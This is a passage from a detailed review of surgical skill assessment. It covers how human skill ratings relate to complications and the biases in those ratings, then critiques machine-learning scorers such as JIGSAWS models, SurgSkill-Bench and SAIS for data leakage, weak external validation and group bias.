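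Duration matters for GEARS too, because the model adjusted for it. The adjustment means comparing surgeons who took the same time. If unskilled surgeons work slowly and long operations cause complications, this leaves out the harm that poor skill causes by making operations longer. But if difficult patients cause long operations, low scores and complications, the model should adjust for duration.

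The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Duration and GEARS had a correlation of −0.275, which means that an extra GEARS point went with an operation about 40 minutes shorter. With an odds ratio of 1.007 per minute, 40 fewer minutes would multiply the odds by about 0.76. Multiplying that by the adjusted odds ratio of 1.22 gives about 0.92. Without the adjustment, an extra point might therefore have gone with odds about 8 percent lower, but with 164 patients that would still be indistinguishable from no effect.

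Researchers have also proposed replacing ratings with speed, because a computer can measure time easily. *Vascular pedicle dissection time in laparoscopic colectomies as a novel marker* (de Burlet, Tranter-Entwistle and colleagues, 2025) reports how long surgeons took to free the blood vessels supplying the part of the bowel to be removed, in 154 keyhole operations in New Zealand. Two surgeons also scored each video with a rubric for bowel surgery. In left-sided operations, freeing the vessels took a median of 46 minutes in the lowest-scoring third and about 27 in the highest. Leaks, serious complications and readmissions did not differ between the thirds, but the whole study had only four leaks, and the researchers acknowledge that it was too small to compare complications.

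They nevertheless believe that a slow dissection means a higher risk of complications, because slowness goes with low scores and earlier studies linked low scores to worse outcomes. This doesn't follow. If slowness had a correlation of 0.5 with low scores, and low scores had the same correlation with complications, the correlation between slowness and complications could be anything from −0.5 to 1. The scores might predict complications because they also reflect things unrelated to speed. In the Dutch bile duct study, for example, better-scoring joins leaked less often although they took almost as long to sew.

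In other studies, speed is hard to separate from experience. Van den Broek and colleagues found that the pancreas joins in the lowest-scoring quarter came from around a surgeon's 15th operation, while the quicker joins in the highest-scoring quarter came from around the 62nd. In the third Michigan study, operations averaged 65 minutes for the surgeons ranked best for safety and weight loss and 69 minutes for those ranked worst, with a p-value below 0.0001. Even a four-minute gap is statistically clear across 7,023 operations, but it would be a poor reason to tell surgeons to hurry.

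### How much a few surgeons can show

The Illinois bowel study found a correlation of −0.54 between ratings and complications, and the Michigan sleeve study found 0.213. These look like opposite results. To see how uncertain they are, a statistician can convert each correlation r to a quantity z, whose uncertainty depends only on the number of surgeons n:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

standard error of z = 1 / √(n − 3)

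For Illinois, with 17 surgeons, z is −0.604 with a standard error of 0.267, which converts back to a 95 percent interval of about −0.81 to −0.08 for the correlation. For Michigan, with 25 surgeons, the interval is about −0.20 to 0.56. The intervals overlap between −0.20 and −0.08, so both studies are compatible with a weak tendency for higher-rated surgeons to have fewer complications.

Two studies can differ even when their intervals overlap, and a direct test of the difference between these two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.02. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation, and the ratings may have been more informative for bowel surgery, where surgeons have to join the bowel and complications are far more common.

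Unreliable measurement also makes correlations look weaker. The attenuation formula gives the correlation that researchers should expect to see:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcomes)

Suppose skill and safety have a true correlation of 0.6, the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, and surgeons' complication rates have a reliability of 0.4. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.6 × √0.32, or 0.34. A study with 25 surgeons would have less than a 40 percent chance of detecting a correlation of that size at statistical significance. An 80 percent chance would require about 66 surgeons.

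A reliability of 0.4 is realistic for the complication rates of surgeons with few cases. For example, surgeons' true complication rates might average 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each surgeon's observed rate is based on 80 patients, chance accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in observed rates, so the reliability is 0.40. With 1,000 patients each, it rises to 0.89. Attenuation is therefore a more plausible explanation for weak correlations in studies of rare operations than among the busiest surgeons in Michigan. It can't explain a correlation in the wrong direction, because it only shrinks correlations toward zero.

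Range compression has a similar effect, but only when the differences between surgeons' scores shrink and the raters' errors don't. If raters used half the scale but kept every surgeon in the right place relative to the others, the correlation with outcomes wouldn't change. Favazza and colleagues had no figures on agreement between their raters, but if two raters typically differed by about one point out of 25, roughly half of the variation in the averaged scores would be error.

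The New Zealand ratings have the same weakness. Half of the operations scored between 32.5 and 35.5, and a third surgeon stepped in only if the first two surgeons' scores differed by more than three points. The first two could therefore disagree by the full width of that range without a third opinion.

A compressed score may also miss a real improvement. In *Association of Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills and Outcomes* (2024), five urologists had videos of their prostate operations scored and discussed them with colleagues. Their GEARS scores barely changed, rising by 0.01 points a month, but sepsis and collections of fluid in the pelvis became less common than in the year before. The evidence for this improvement is thin. The p-values were 0.05 and 0.049, and there was no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital could have produced it. If the improvement was real, the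 surgeons either improved in ways that GEARS doesn't measure or changed something other than their technique.

### Harder patients

Harder cases can hide the benefit of a surgeon's skill. Suppose an excellent surgeon halves every patient's risk of a complication, and colleagues therefore send this surgeon patients with twice the usual risk. The surgeon's complication rate will be average. Risk adjustment may not correct for this, because a registry may record a patient's weight and diabetes but not scar tissue from an earlier operation.

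In studies that score every operation, difficulty can instead create a false link between scores and outcomes, and de Burlet and colleagues found evidence of how this might happen. Patients in the lowest-scoring third had a median body mass index of 29, compared with 25 in the highest-scoring third. The researchers think fatty tissue around the bowel bleeds and tears more easily, and their rubric deducts marks for both. A surgeon may therefore score lower for operating on a heavier patient, who may also be more likely to have complications whoever operates.

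Because of these two effects, we can't assume that the positive studies are all too optimistic or the negative ones all too pessimistic. Difficulty could plausibly explain the weak results in Michigan, where each surgeon's rating came from one chosen video and the complications came from other patients. It is a less convincing explanation of Favazza and colleagues' result, because they scored operations and counted complications from those same operations. Hard cases should have lowered the scores and raised the complications, which would have made GEARS look better than it is.

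### Changing only the style

Style and skill usually occur together in the same surgeon, so comparing ratings with hospital records cannot prove that raters reward style. Researchers can separate them experimentally by taking one recording, changing a visible feature that made no difference to the patient, and showing the original and altered versions to different raters. The surgeon did the same things to the tissue in both, so any difference in the average score must come from the change.

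Speed is the easiest feature to alter. In *The effect of video playback speed on surgeon technical skill perception*, Kelly, Petersen and colleagues (2020) used ten videos of people moving small objects between pegs with keyhole instruments, five by clear experts and five by clear novices. They played the videos at speeds from 0.4 to 3.6 times normal and had 40 crowd workers score each version on four items of GOALS, for a total between 4 and 20. For every increase of 0.4 in playback speed, the experts' scores rose by an average of 0.72 points and the novices' by 0.24. In a separate test, crowd workers could generally tell when someone had altered the speed.

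*The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill* repeated the experiment with the first minute of the 56 real robotic operations. Each increase of 0.8 in speed raised the GEARS total by 0.16 points for the higher-rated surgeons and 0.27 for the lower-rated ones. The total increase from the slowest to the fastest version was 0.6 points for the higher-rated surgeons and 1.1 for the lower-rated ones. Most scores in the full collection of operations lay between 20 and 22, so the increase for the lower-rated surgeons was about half of that range. At the highest speed, the two groups looked about equally skilled.

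In both experiments, the average score on the other items, such as depth perception and tissue handling, rose about as much as the efficiency score. This is the halo effect, so dropping the efficiency item wouldn't remove the bias. It also gives us less reason to think that a high score for gentleness is independent of how quick the surgeon looks.

Sped-up video also gives raters less time to notice mistakes, and both papers suggest that small errors get "washed out". This may be why the lower-rated surgeons' ratings rose more in the real operations. In the peg transfer experiments, experts' ratings rose more than novices', so Kelly and colleagues propose playing videos faster to make the two groups easier to tell apart. Among practicing surgeons, however, faster playback narrowed the gap between those with higher and lower ratings.

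This bias would explain less than a tenth of the range in surgeons' average ratings in the bypass study, by a rough estimate. The lowest-rated surgeons in that study took 1.4 times as long as the highest-rated. Raising the playback speed from 1 to 1.4 would add about 0.1 points out of 25 in the robotic videos and 0.7 out of 20 for experts moving pegs. That corresponds to between 0.02 and 0.2 points on the bypass study's five-point scale, where the surgeons' average ratings differed by as much as 2.2 points. The estimate is rough because the raters in both playback experiments were laypeople, while the bypass raters were surgeons. Playback speed also leaves out other parts of style, such as hesitation and fluidity.

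*Concordance between expert and nonexpert ratings* compared full videos of trainees with condensed ones. Condensing the videos had no clear effect on scores on any of the four rating scales. If raters gave trainees lower scores simply because they had to watch a long operation, the condensed versions should have scored higher.

Other experiments keep the video the same and change what raters are told about the surgeon. In *Effects of a Resident's Reputation on Laparoscopic Skills Assessment*, Tannenbaum, Walker and colleagues (2021) showed 43 faculty gynecologists the same recording of a resident removing an ovary and fallopian tube. The median OSATS score was 15 out of 20 among those told that the resident had high surgical skills, 13 among those told average and 11 among those told low. This 4-point gap is far larger than the effect of playback speed in the robotic videos, but smaller than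 the nearly 6 points out of 20 that experts moving pegs gained between the slowest and fastest versions. Reputation can't explain the results of most studies linking ratings to complications, because the raters didn't know who the surgeon was, but it could affect the scores supervisors give their own trainees.

Changing the surgeon's apparent gender has had much weaker effects:

- Antonoff, Feldman and Luc (2023), in *Gender Bias in the Evaluation of Surgical Performance*, showed heart surgeons one video of a sewn join and varied only the trainee's pronouns. Men with less than ten years in practice gave male trainees higher scores on a checklist, but the p-value was 0.036 and this was one of several subgroups. The global rating scale seemed less prone to bias.
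- *Assessment of Implicit Gender Bias During Evaluation of Procedural Competency* had 51 emergency medicine faculty score 60 videos each, with the operator's gender either visible or hidden. Showing the gender made no more difference to men's scores than to women's.

A small test of whether race labels affect skill ratings was inconclusive. In *Does Implicit Bias in Raters Affect their Assessment of Skill*, Sasi Kumar, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) asked 37 crowd workers to pick the better of two eye surgery clips, and gave about half of them invented names and pictures of Black and white surgeons. They conclude in the abstract that bias altered the ratings by up to 14 percent, but the confidence interval was consistent with no effect. The estimated effect was larger when the two clips were close in quality and disappeared when one was plainly better. If that pattern is real, irrelevant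 cues would matter most in comparisons between practicing surgeons, whose scores are close together.

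## Models trained to reproduce human skill scores

Expert raters are slow and expensive, and researchers have been trying to automate their work since at least 2001. An automated scorer takes a recording of an operation or a practice task and produces a skill score. Researchers usually build one by fitting a model to recordings that people have already scored. The model is fast and consistent, but it may reproduce the raters' habits, such as giving higher scores for quick hands.

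### How an automated scorer works

In *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026) built seven scorers that follow the usual steps. They used JIGSAWS, a public dataset from Johns Hopkins University and the robot maker Intuitive Surgical, in which eight surgeons practice simple tasks with a surgical robot. Thirty times a second, the robot logs 76 measurements, including the position, speed and rotation of its arms, while a camera films the instruments. A heart surgeon scored each suturing trial from 1 to 5 on six items of OSATS, the general rubric for surgical skill.

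Hu and colleagues cut each recording into overlapping windows of about 1.7 seconds and reduced each window to features, a smaller set of numbers meant to carry the useful information. The motion features were the distance between the two hands, how quickly that distance changed, and how fast each hand moved and turned. An image-recognition network converted each video frame into a list of numbers. Another network combined the features and predicted the six scores.

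Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to the human scores. A common measure of the remaining gap is the mean squared error:

error = average of (predicted score − human score)²

If the surgeon gave a 4, a prediction of 3.5 adds 0.25 to the sum and a prediction of 2 adds 4, so large misses count far more than small ones. Researchers then test the model on recordings they held back from training.

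The surgeon gave one set of scores for each whole trial, so Hu and colleagues had to use the same scores for every window in a trial. A clumsy stitch in a good trial therefore gets a high score. The models' moment-by-moment scores are hard to check because no human scored the individual moments.

### From motion data to video

*Machine learning for technical skill assessment in surgery* (Lam, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 66 studies of automated scoring. Early researchers favored hidden Markov models. These treat a task as a series of stages, such as positioning a needle and pulling it through, which the computer can't observe directly. The model estimates the most likely sequence of stages from the instrument movements, and researchers can use the way a surgeon passes from one stage to the next as evidence of skill. These models need relatively little data, but someone has to choose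 the features by hand.

Researchers then turned to support vector machines, which separate groups such as novices and experts with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. More recently they have preferred neural networks, which can learn useful features directly from the recordings but need much more data. In Lam and colleagues' review, half of the studies from 2019 onward used neural networks.

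*Technical skill assessment in minimally invasive surgery using artificial intelligence* (Pedrett, Mascagni and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies published between 2016 and 2023, 34 of which used deep learning (neural networks with many layers). In the earlier review, 40 studies used only motion data and 19 used only video or images, while in this one 25 used video and 22 used motion data. Video is easier to get because every keyhole operation already uses a camera, whereas motion data requires a robot or special sensors.

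Testing improved less than the models did. In the 50 studies that Pedrett and colleagues reviewed, accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 percent, but only 11 studies used recordings of real operations. Four tested a model on a second, independent dataset, and eight had a low risk of bias. No hospital was using any of the models routinely. In the 66 studies that Lam and colleagues reviewed, 20 had fewer than ten participants and only one checked its scores against patient outcomes.

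A more recent review, *Automated and Artificial Intelligence (AI)-derived performance assessment in surgical simulation* (Khalifa, Tahhan and colleagues, 2025), found similar problems in 29 studies from 2010 to 2025. Most still trained models on labeled examples, and the studies did not consistently document whether the scores were reliable or valid.

### What agreement with raters can show

A model fitted to ratings learns whatever helps to predict them. If raters give higher marks to fast surgeons, the model will learn to do the same, whether or not fast surgeons are safer. It will also learn any bias raters have for or against a group of surgeons.

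Testing the model against more ratings from the same people won't reveal that it has learned their bias. Suppose 80 percent of the variation in raters' scores comes from differences in skill and 20 percent comes from speed, which is unrelated to skill. A model that measured skill perfectly and ignored speed would have a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with the raters' scores, while one that also copied their preference for speed would have a correlation of 1. A researcher who chose the model that agreed best with the raters would therefore pick the biased one.

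A model fitted to many ratings can still improve on an individual rater, because it tends to average out random errors, such as missing a dropped needle. But averaging doesn't remove a preference that all the raters share, however many there are. To show that a model measures more than its raters do, researchers need evidence from outside the ratings, such as patients' complications.

One surgeon gave all the OSATS scores for suturing in JIGSAWS, so a model that predicts them well has mainly learned one person's judgment. Hu and colleagues note that evaluators often give similar scores on every item (the halo effect), so a model that predicts all six item scores accurately may have learned little more than one overall impression.

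Most of the 66 studies in Lam and colleagues' review classified people as novices or experts instead of rating their skill. They usually did this by training or number of operations, but 13 didn't specify how they had decided. A model fitted to those labels learns to recognize experience, and sometimes only experience with the equipment. Lam and colleagues describe a study that compared expert robotic surgeons with training specialists, who had practiced a great deal on the robot but were not surgeons. The automated measures did not differ significantly between the two groups.

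### Recognizing the surgeon instead of the skill

Data leakage occurs when a model gets information in training that gives away answers in the test. Neighboring windows in Hu and colleagues' paper share 80 percent of their content, so splitting a trial's windows between the training and test sets would test the model on material nearly identical to what it was trained on. Keeping all of a trial's windows in one set prevents this, but the model can still recognize a surgeon whose other trials were in the training set.

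The 103 trials in JIGSAWS cover suturing, knot tying and needle passing, with up to five attempts by each surgeon at each task. Besides the OSATS scores, every surgeon has a label of novice, intermediate or expert, based on reported hours of robotic experience. The label is the same for all of a surgeon's trials. Researchers usually test models on JIGSAWS in two ways:

- Leaving out a trial: the model trains on four attempts by every surgeon and is tested on the fifth, and the researchers repeat this for each attempt.
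- Leaving out a surgeon: the model trains on seven surgeons and is tested on the eighth, and the researchers repeat this for each surgeon.

When researchers test a model on a left-out trial, its training data already includes other trials by the same surgeon, with the same skill label. The model can score perfectly by identifying the surgeon and giving that label, without learning anything about skill. Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment...*, point out that surgeons are easy to recognize on video from their tempo, instrument handling and scene arrangement. All 12 versions of their model were 100 percent accurate on all three tasks when a trial was left out, but accuracy ranged from 75.0 to 97.3 percent when a surgeon was left out.

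The table compares the two tests. It includes older studies by Tao and colleagues (2012) and Forestier and colleagues (2017), which Lam and colleagues list. Hu and colleagues predicted OSATS scores instead of experience labels, so their figures are average rank correlations.

| Study | Model or task | Trial left out | Surgeon left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Hidden Markov models | 94.4–97.4% | 26.9–59.0% |
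| Forestier and colleagues | Suturing | 93.7% | 88.3% |
| Forestier and colleagues | Needle passing | 81.1% | 75.3% |
| Rezaei and colleagues | 12 versions, three tasks | 100% | 75.0–97.3% |
| Hu and colleagues | Single images | 0.898 | 0.568 |
| Hu and colleagues | Images in sequence | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| Hu and colleagues | Motion data, transformer network | 0.560 | −0.013 |

The size of the drop varies a lot, so a high score with a trial left out doesn't prove that a model relies on recognizing people. But testing only that way can make the wrong model look best. Hu and colleagues' image-only model came first of seven with a trial left out and sixth with a surgeon left out. The model that followed images over time scored almost as well with a surgeon left out as with a trial left out. In both tests, it also beat the models that combined video with motion data. Hu and colleagues still conclude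 that combining the two works best, based partly on graphs of moment-by-moment scores in sample trials.

Leaving out a surgeon is a fairer test, but JIGSAWS has only eight surgeons. The number of trials at each level implies that four are novices, two are intermediates and two are experts, so a model tested on one expert has only one other to learn from. Nine of Rezaei and colleagues' 12 versions used only some of the available features, and their accuracy on every task was either 75.0 or 87.5 percent. A model would average exactly 75.0 or 87.5 percent if it classified every trial correctly for six or seven of the surgeons and every trial wrongly for the rest. The effective sample size may therefore be closer to eight surgeons than to 103 trials. Even if a model classified all eight surgeons correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy would start at 63 percent.

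Rezaei and colleagues call the best version's average of 96.9 percent an upper estimate, because they picked that version after seeing how all 12 did on the test.

Leaving out a trial is not good enough even for a hospital that will only score its own surgeons, unless the labels change as the surgeons improve. In JIGSAWS the experience labels are fixed, so a model that had learned to recognize a particular novice would still label that person a novice after months of practice. A training program needs a score that can reflect the improvement.

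### SurgSkill-Bench

A newer dataset has many more videos than JIGSAWS has suturing trials, but this kind of leakage could still occur. *SurgSkill-Bench* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 214 clips of simulated surgical tasks, each about a minute long. At least two experts scored every clip on six OSATS items, and the researchers trained models to predict the average score for each item. They kept each clip entirely in the training set or the test set, but their records of who performed which clip were incomplete, so clips of the same person could appear in both sets. Dang and colleagues say that the results don't show how well the models would do with new participants.

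One of Dang and colleagues' measures is the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random high-scoring clip above a random low-scoring one. They define "high" as above the dataset's median, a cutoff they warn has no clinical meaning. Using the median splits the clips into two groups without anyone having to set a standard, but some clips would count as high even if every trainee were incompetent.

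The models used only 16 of the more than 3,000 frames in each clip. With evenly spaced frames, about one every four seconds, a video model called VideoMAE had an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. The researchers then used a program that kept a frame only if it looked sufficiently different from the last one it had kept, which left about 80 per clip, and gave the models 16 of those. VideoMAE's AUROC rose to 0.86, and the AUROCs of the five other models rose by between 0.17 and 0.30.

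The new frames may have shown more of the important moments. Trainees pause and repeat themselves, so evenly spaced frames can miss many of these moments. But frames that differ strongly from one another may also reveal more of the setting, such as the camera position or the lighting, which could help a model recognize a person or a recording session. Testing the model on participants left out of training could help separate these explanations.

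The baseline is also puzzling. With evenly spaced frames, VideoMAE's predictions showed moderate agreement beyond chance with the rounded human scores (kappa 0.56), yet the model could hardly tell high-scoring clips from low-scoring ones. The improvement from 0.57 to 0.86 may therefore exaggerate how much the choice of frames mattered.

With the new frames, VideoMAE's mean squared error was 0.04, so it typically missed the human score by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. This is surprisingly accurate, because the human scores contain random errors that a model shouldn't be able to predict from the video. If each clip had two raters whose scores either matched or differed by one point, the scores would have to match at least 84 percent of the time for their average to contain so little random error. Dang and colleagues don't report how often their raters agreed, but the two trained assessors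 in Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' study matched on only 49 percent of their GEARS scores. The raters in SurgSkill-Bench may have been unusually consistent. Or they may have been generous or harsh to the same trainee across several clips, and the model learned this by recognizing the trainee.

Dang and colleagues also gave the models the experts' written comments. This raised the AUROC of another model, ViViT, from 0.55 to 0.81 with evenly spaced frames, and the best result with the new frames was 0.88. These figures don't show that a model can grade independently, because the comments came from the same experts who gave the scores. An expert who writes that a trainee handled the tissue roughly has nearly stated the score for that item. The method also requires an expert to watch the clip first, which automation is supposed to make unnecessary. Dang and colleagues report these results separately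 and call them "post hoc assisted prediction". They did not report results for a model given only the comments, which would have shown how well the text alone predicts the score.

### New videos from the same hospital

Even a test on surgeons left out of training uses recordings from one place and time. External validation tests a model on data from a different source. *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill* (Wan, Peven and colleagues, 2024) did this for a step in cataract surgery in which the surgeon tears a round opening in the capsule around the lens. The researchers trained models on 99 videos to separate expert from novice performances, as rated by an experienced surgeon, then tested 13 of the models on 51 videos recorded at the same institution a few years later.

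These models had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.88 on the original dataset, but between 0.22 and 0.67 on the later videos. One of the two models that had reached 0.88 fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Four of the 13 models labeled more than 90 percent of the novice performances as expert.

A fifth model probably did so too. Its published sensitivity is 0.07, meaning that it recognized 7 percent of the expert videos. But the later set contained only five expert videos, so the lowest possible figure above zero is 20 percent. The confidence intervals suggest that the paper has this model's results for expert and novice videos swapped. Wan and colleagues count this result as evidence that one of their methods makes models better at identifying novices, but the corrected figures would show the opposite.

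The later videos showed only residents, whereas the original set also included expert surgeons, so the models had to separate people who were closer in skill. The step also took longer, about six minutes on average compared with two and a half in the original set. Wan and colleagues say that the videos differed mainly in speed and length, and that expert performances were much rarer in the later set. Slowness alone doesn't explain the poor results, because a model that had learned to treat slow surgeons as novices would have labeled too many of these videos novice, and several models made the opposite mistake. Those models may have relied on some other feature of the original videos.

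The estimates are very uncertain because there were only five expert videos. The confidence interval for the model that fell to 0.50 runs from 0.26 to 0.73. Wan and colleagues also trained some models to focus on the instrument tips, so that irrelevant parts of the image would have less influence. Two of these models had the best results on the later videos, both 0.67, but another scored only 0.23.

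### What computers can measure and what surgeons value

An automated scorer can only use what its data contain. In Hu and colleagues' graphs of moment-by-moment scores, the motion-only model often gave high marks while a surgeon pulled a needle through, and the video model gave low marks at the same moments. They suggest that the motion-only model gave high marks because the pull was smooth, while the video model gave low marks because the tissue was visibly stretching, sometimes so far that it might tear. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible, and it would mean that the motion-only model gave high marks for style because its data contained nothing about the harm.

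Researchers sometimes build a preference for smoothness into a model. Rezaei and colleagues gave theirs a measure of jerk, or how abruptly acceleration changes, because novices often move less smoothly than experts. They calculated jerk from changes in the video features, not from the instruments' paths. Including this measure raised accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points.

A computer could also measure particular features directly instead of imitating raters, but then someone has to decide which features matter. In *Expert Consensus on Criteria for the Automated Assessment of Laparoscopic Camera Navigation*, Ebrahimzadeh, Esmaeili and colleagues (2026) asked surgeons which features matter in handling the camera during keyhole surgery. An assistant, often a trainee, usually holds the camera, and the surgeon depends on the picture. Twenty-three surgeons rated the importance of 14 aspects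 of camera work and chose the five they considered most essential. The researchers then judged from published work how well computers can measure each aspect. In the last column below, "High" means that computers can measure the aspect with more than 90 percent accuracy on video of real operations, and fast enough to keep up with the camera.

| Aspect of camera work | Surgeons rating it very or extremely important | Surgeons choosing it in their top five | How well computers can measure it |
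|---|---|---|---|
| Centering the action | 100% | 19 | High |
| Focus | 100% | 11 | High |
| Keeping everything relevant in view | 96% | 15 | High |
| Understanding the stage of the operation | 78% | 3 | Low |
| Anticipating the surgeon's needs | 74% | 7 | Low |
| Avoiding collisions | 65% | 2 | Low |
| Economy of motion | 43% | 3 | Medium |
| Smoothness | 35% | 1 | High |

The three aspects that surgeons valued most are all easy to measure, but so is smoothness, which they ranked last. Far more of them thought anticipating the surgeon's needs was important. Computers still do this poorly because it requires some understanding of what will happen next. A scorer that included whatever was easy to measure would count smoothness and leave out anticipation.

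The survey records opinions, mostly from one German hospital, and nobody compared them with patient outcomes. Smooth camera work may matter less than smooth handling of a needle. Current methods don't measure even the top-ranked aspect, centering, quite as surgeons understand it. They check whether the tips of the instruments are near the middle of the picture. If bleeding started at the edge, a good assistant might turn the camera toward it, and the centering score would fall.

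## Tests of automated scores for bias and against patient outcomes

A model can agree well with human raters on average and still misjudge one group of surgeons more often than another. Researchers have checked for this bias in SAIS, a system that scores suturing in robotic surgery. Others have compared automated measures with how well patients recovered.

### Underskilling and overskilling

SAIS (surgical AI system) scores the step of a prostate removal in which the surgeon sews the bladder to the urethra with about 24 stitches. It rates two skills as high or low from video clips of up to 30 seconds. Needle handling is low if the surgeon grasps the needle three or more times before using it. Needle driving is low if the surgeon makes four or more adjustments while pushing the needle through the tissue, or backs it out completely. Human raters labeled the training clips by these rules, without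 knowing who was operating.

The developers trained SAIS at the University of Southern California (USC), on 912 needle-handling clips and 530 needle-driving clips from 78 operations. They then tested it on other USC operations and at hospitals in Gronau, Germany, and Houston. Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023), in *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*, examined two kinds of mistake. Underskilling means scoring good work as poor, and overskilling means scoring poor work as good. They measured them with two proportions:

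negative predictive value = correct low scores / all low scores

positive predictive value = correct high scores / all high scores

If SAIS gives 100 clips a low score and the raters agree about 75 of them, the negative predictive value is 0.75 and the other 25 clips are underskilled. The system has an underskilling bias if this value differs between groups of surgeons, and an overskilling bias if the positive predictive value does. SAIS had both. The paper's main results concern underskilling:

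| Skill | Hospital | Groups compared | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle handling | USC | Novices / experts | 0.71 / 0.75 |
| Needle driving | USC | Novices / experts | 0.85 / 0.75 |
| Needle driving | Houston | Novices / experts | 0.57 / 0.80 |
| Needle handling | USC | Smaller / larger prostates | 0.71 / 0.75 |
| Needle handling | Gronau | Smaller / larger prostates | 0.80 / 0.93 |
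| Needle handling | Houston | Smaller / larger prostates | 0.73 / 0.88 |

Experts here are surgeons who have done more than 100 robotic operations. Surgeons don't control the size of a patient's prostate, and hospitals differ in the patients they see, so a model that is less accurate for small prostates could put all the surgeons at a hospital at a disadvantage. The researchers had too few surgeons to compare them by race or sex. In a separate test on medical students practicing with a robot, SAIS underrated men's skill more than women's.

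For needle driving, the automated scores were biased against experts at USC and against novices in Houston. The Houston result is weak evidence because the videos came from only five surgeons, so one of the two groups had at most two surgeons.

Some of the gaps may also have little to do with how accurately SAIS rates each group. Negative predictive value depends on how much poor work a group does as well as on the model's mistakes, and in this data the raters gave low scores to 65 percent of novices' clips and 45 percent of experts'. Suppose a model gives low scores to 75 percent of poor clips and 25 percent of good ones, whoever is operating. Its negative predictive value would be 0.85 for novices and 0.71 for experts, because experts have more good clips that can be wrongly marked down. The needle-driving figures from USC look much like this. In needle handling, low scores were less reliable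 for novices even though novices did more poor work, so SAIS probably was less accurate for them.

Kiyasseh and colleagues considered whether SAIS was responding to the effortless look of expert surgeons and not to the raters' criteria. They ran two checks:

- They predicted the raters' scores from SAIS's output and the surgeon's experience together. The output still mattered, with an odds ratio of 2.27.
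- They retrained SAIS on equal numbers of good and poor clips from novices and experts. The bias stayed the same.

They conclude that SAIS is unlikely to depend on features that only correlate with experience. The first check can't show this, because a model that based its ratings partly on how effortless a surgeon looked could still predict scores among surgeons with the same experience. The second check is better evidence, but it doesn't identify the cause of the bias.

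Both checks also treat the human ratings as correct. The raters judged needle driving by its smoothness, reasoning that smooth driving is less likely to injure tissue. Neither check would show whether SAIS had learned a preference for style from their ratings.

### Do the highlighted frames match what people mark?

When SAIS scores a clip, it gives each frame a weight, called attention, which is supposed to reflect how much that frame counts toward the score. A trainee could use these weights to find the moment that went wrong. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) reports an explanation audit, which checked whether the frames with the most attention were the ones that people considered relevant.

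Two trained raters watched clips already labeled as poor and marked the seconds that showed the fault, typically about 30 percent of a clip. The researchers compared these marks with SAIS's highlights using precision, the share of highlighted frames that the raters had also marked, and recall, the share of marked frames that SAIS had highlighted. A system that highlights every frame has perfect recall but is useless as feedback. The researchers therefore varied how much attention a frame needed to count as highlighted and summarized the results as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

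At USC, the area was 0.488 for needle handling and 0.428 for needle driving. Highlighting frames at random would give about 0.30, the share of frames that people marked, so SAIS did better than chance but often highlighted the wrong moments. For needle handling at USC, the highlights were more accurate for smaller prostates (0.54) than for larger ones (0.47). Gronau showed no such gap, and in Houston the gap was reversed.

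The audit covered only clips of poor technique, because faults are easier to mark than strengths. We therefore don't know what SAIS bases its high scores on, and a bias toward surgery that looks effortless would matter most in those scores.

### TWIX

The same researchers tried to improve SAIS by teaching it which frames people had marked. They call the method TWIX, for "training with explanations". It works as follows:

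1. Two raters mark the relevant seconds of each poor clip. If one marks seconds 0 to 5 and the other 1 to 6, only seconds 1 to 5 count.
2. SAIS processes the clip as usual and represents each frame as a list of numbers.
3. A small added network uses those numbers to estimate p, the probability that people marked the frame.
4. Training reduces the sum of two errors, one for the skill score and one for the frames.
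5. On a new clip, the system gives a skill score and an importance estimate for each frame, with no human marks.

The error for the frames is

importance error = −sum over frames of [y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a marked frame and 0 for any other. An estimate of 0.9 for a marked frame adds about 0.1 to the error, while an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.3. (The published formula has y and 1 − y the other way round. This is presumably a misprint, since it would train the network to pick out irrelevant frames.) Both tasks use the same underlying network, so learning to find the marked frames can also change the skill scores.

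In the table, "match" is the area under the precision-recall curve, and the AUROC measures how well SAIS tells good clips from poor ones.

| Skill | Hospital | Match before | Match with TWIX | AUROC before | AUROC with TWIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle handling | USC | 0.488 | 0.677 | 0.849 | 0.859 |
| Needle handling | Gronau | 0.629 | 0.724 | 0.873 | 0.885 |
| Needle handling | Houston | 0.551 | 0.697 | 0.795 | 0.794 |
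| Needle driving | USC | 0.428 | Little change | 0.822 | 0.850 |
| Needle driving | Gronau | – | Little change | 0.800 | 0.837 |
| Needle driving | Houston | – | Little change | 0.728 | 0.757 |

Kiyasseh and colleagues suggest that SAIS became more accurate because it learned to focus on the relevant frames. The table doesn't fit this explanation well. For needle handling, the highlights improved a lot but the scores barely did, while for needle driving, the scores improved but the highlights didn't. The extra task may have helped in some other way, for example by making it harder for the network to memorize its training clips.

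A good match also doesn't prove that the skill score depends on the highlighted frames. The importance estimates come from an added network trained to imitate human marks, and the part of SAIS that produces the score could be using something else. A more direct test would be to remove the highlighted frames and see whether the score changes.

TWIX reduced underskilling in most comparisons, but by very different amounts. When the researchers grouped surgeons by the size of the prostates they operated on, TWIX raised the worse-off group's negative predictive value for needle driving by 19 percent at USC and 1 percent in Gronau. For experts at USC, the paper gives the improvement as 20 percent in one place and 32 percent in another. The smaller figure is more believable, because a 32 percent rise from 0.75 would mean almost every low score was correct.

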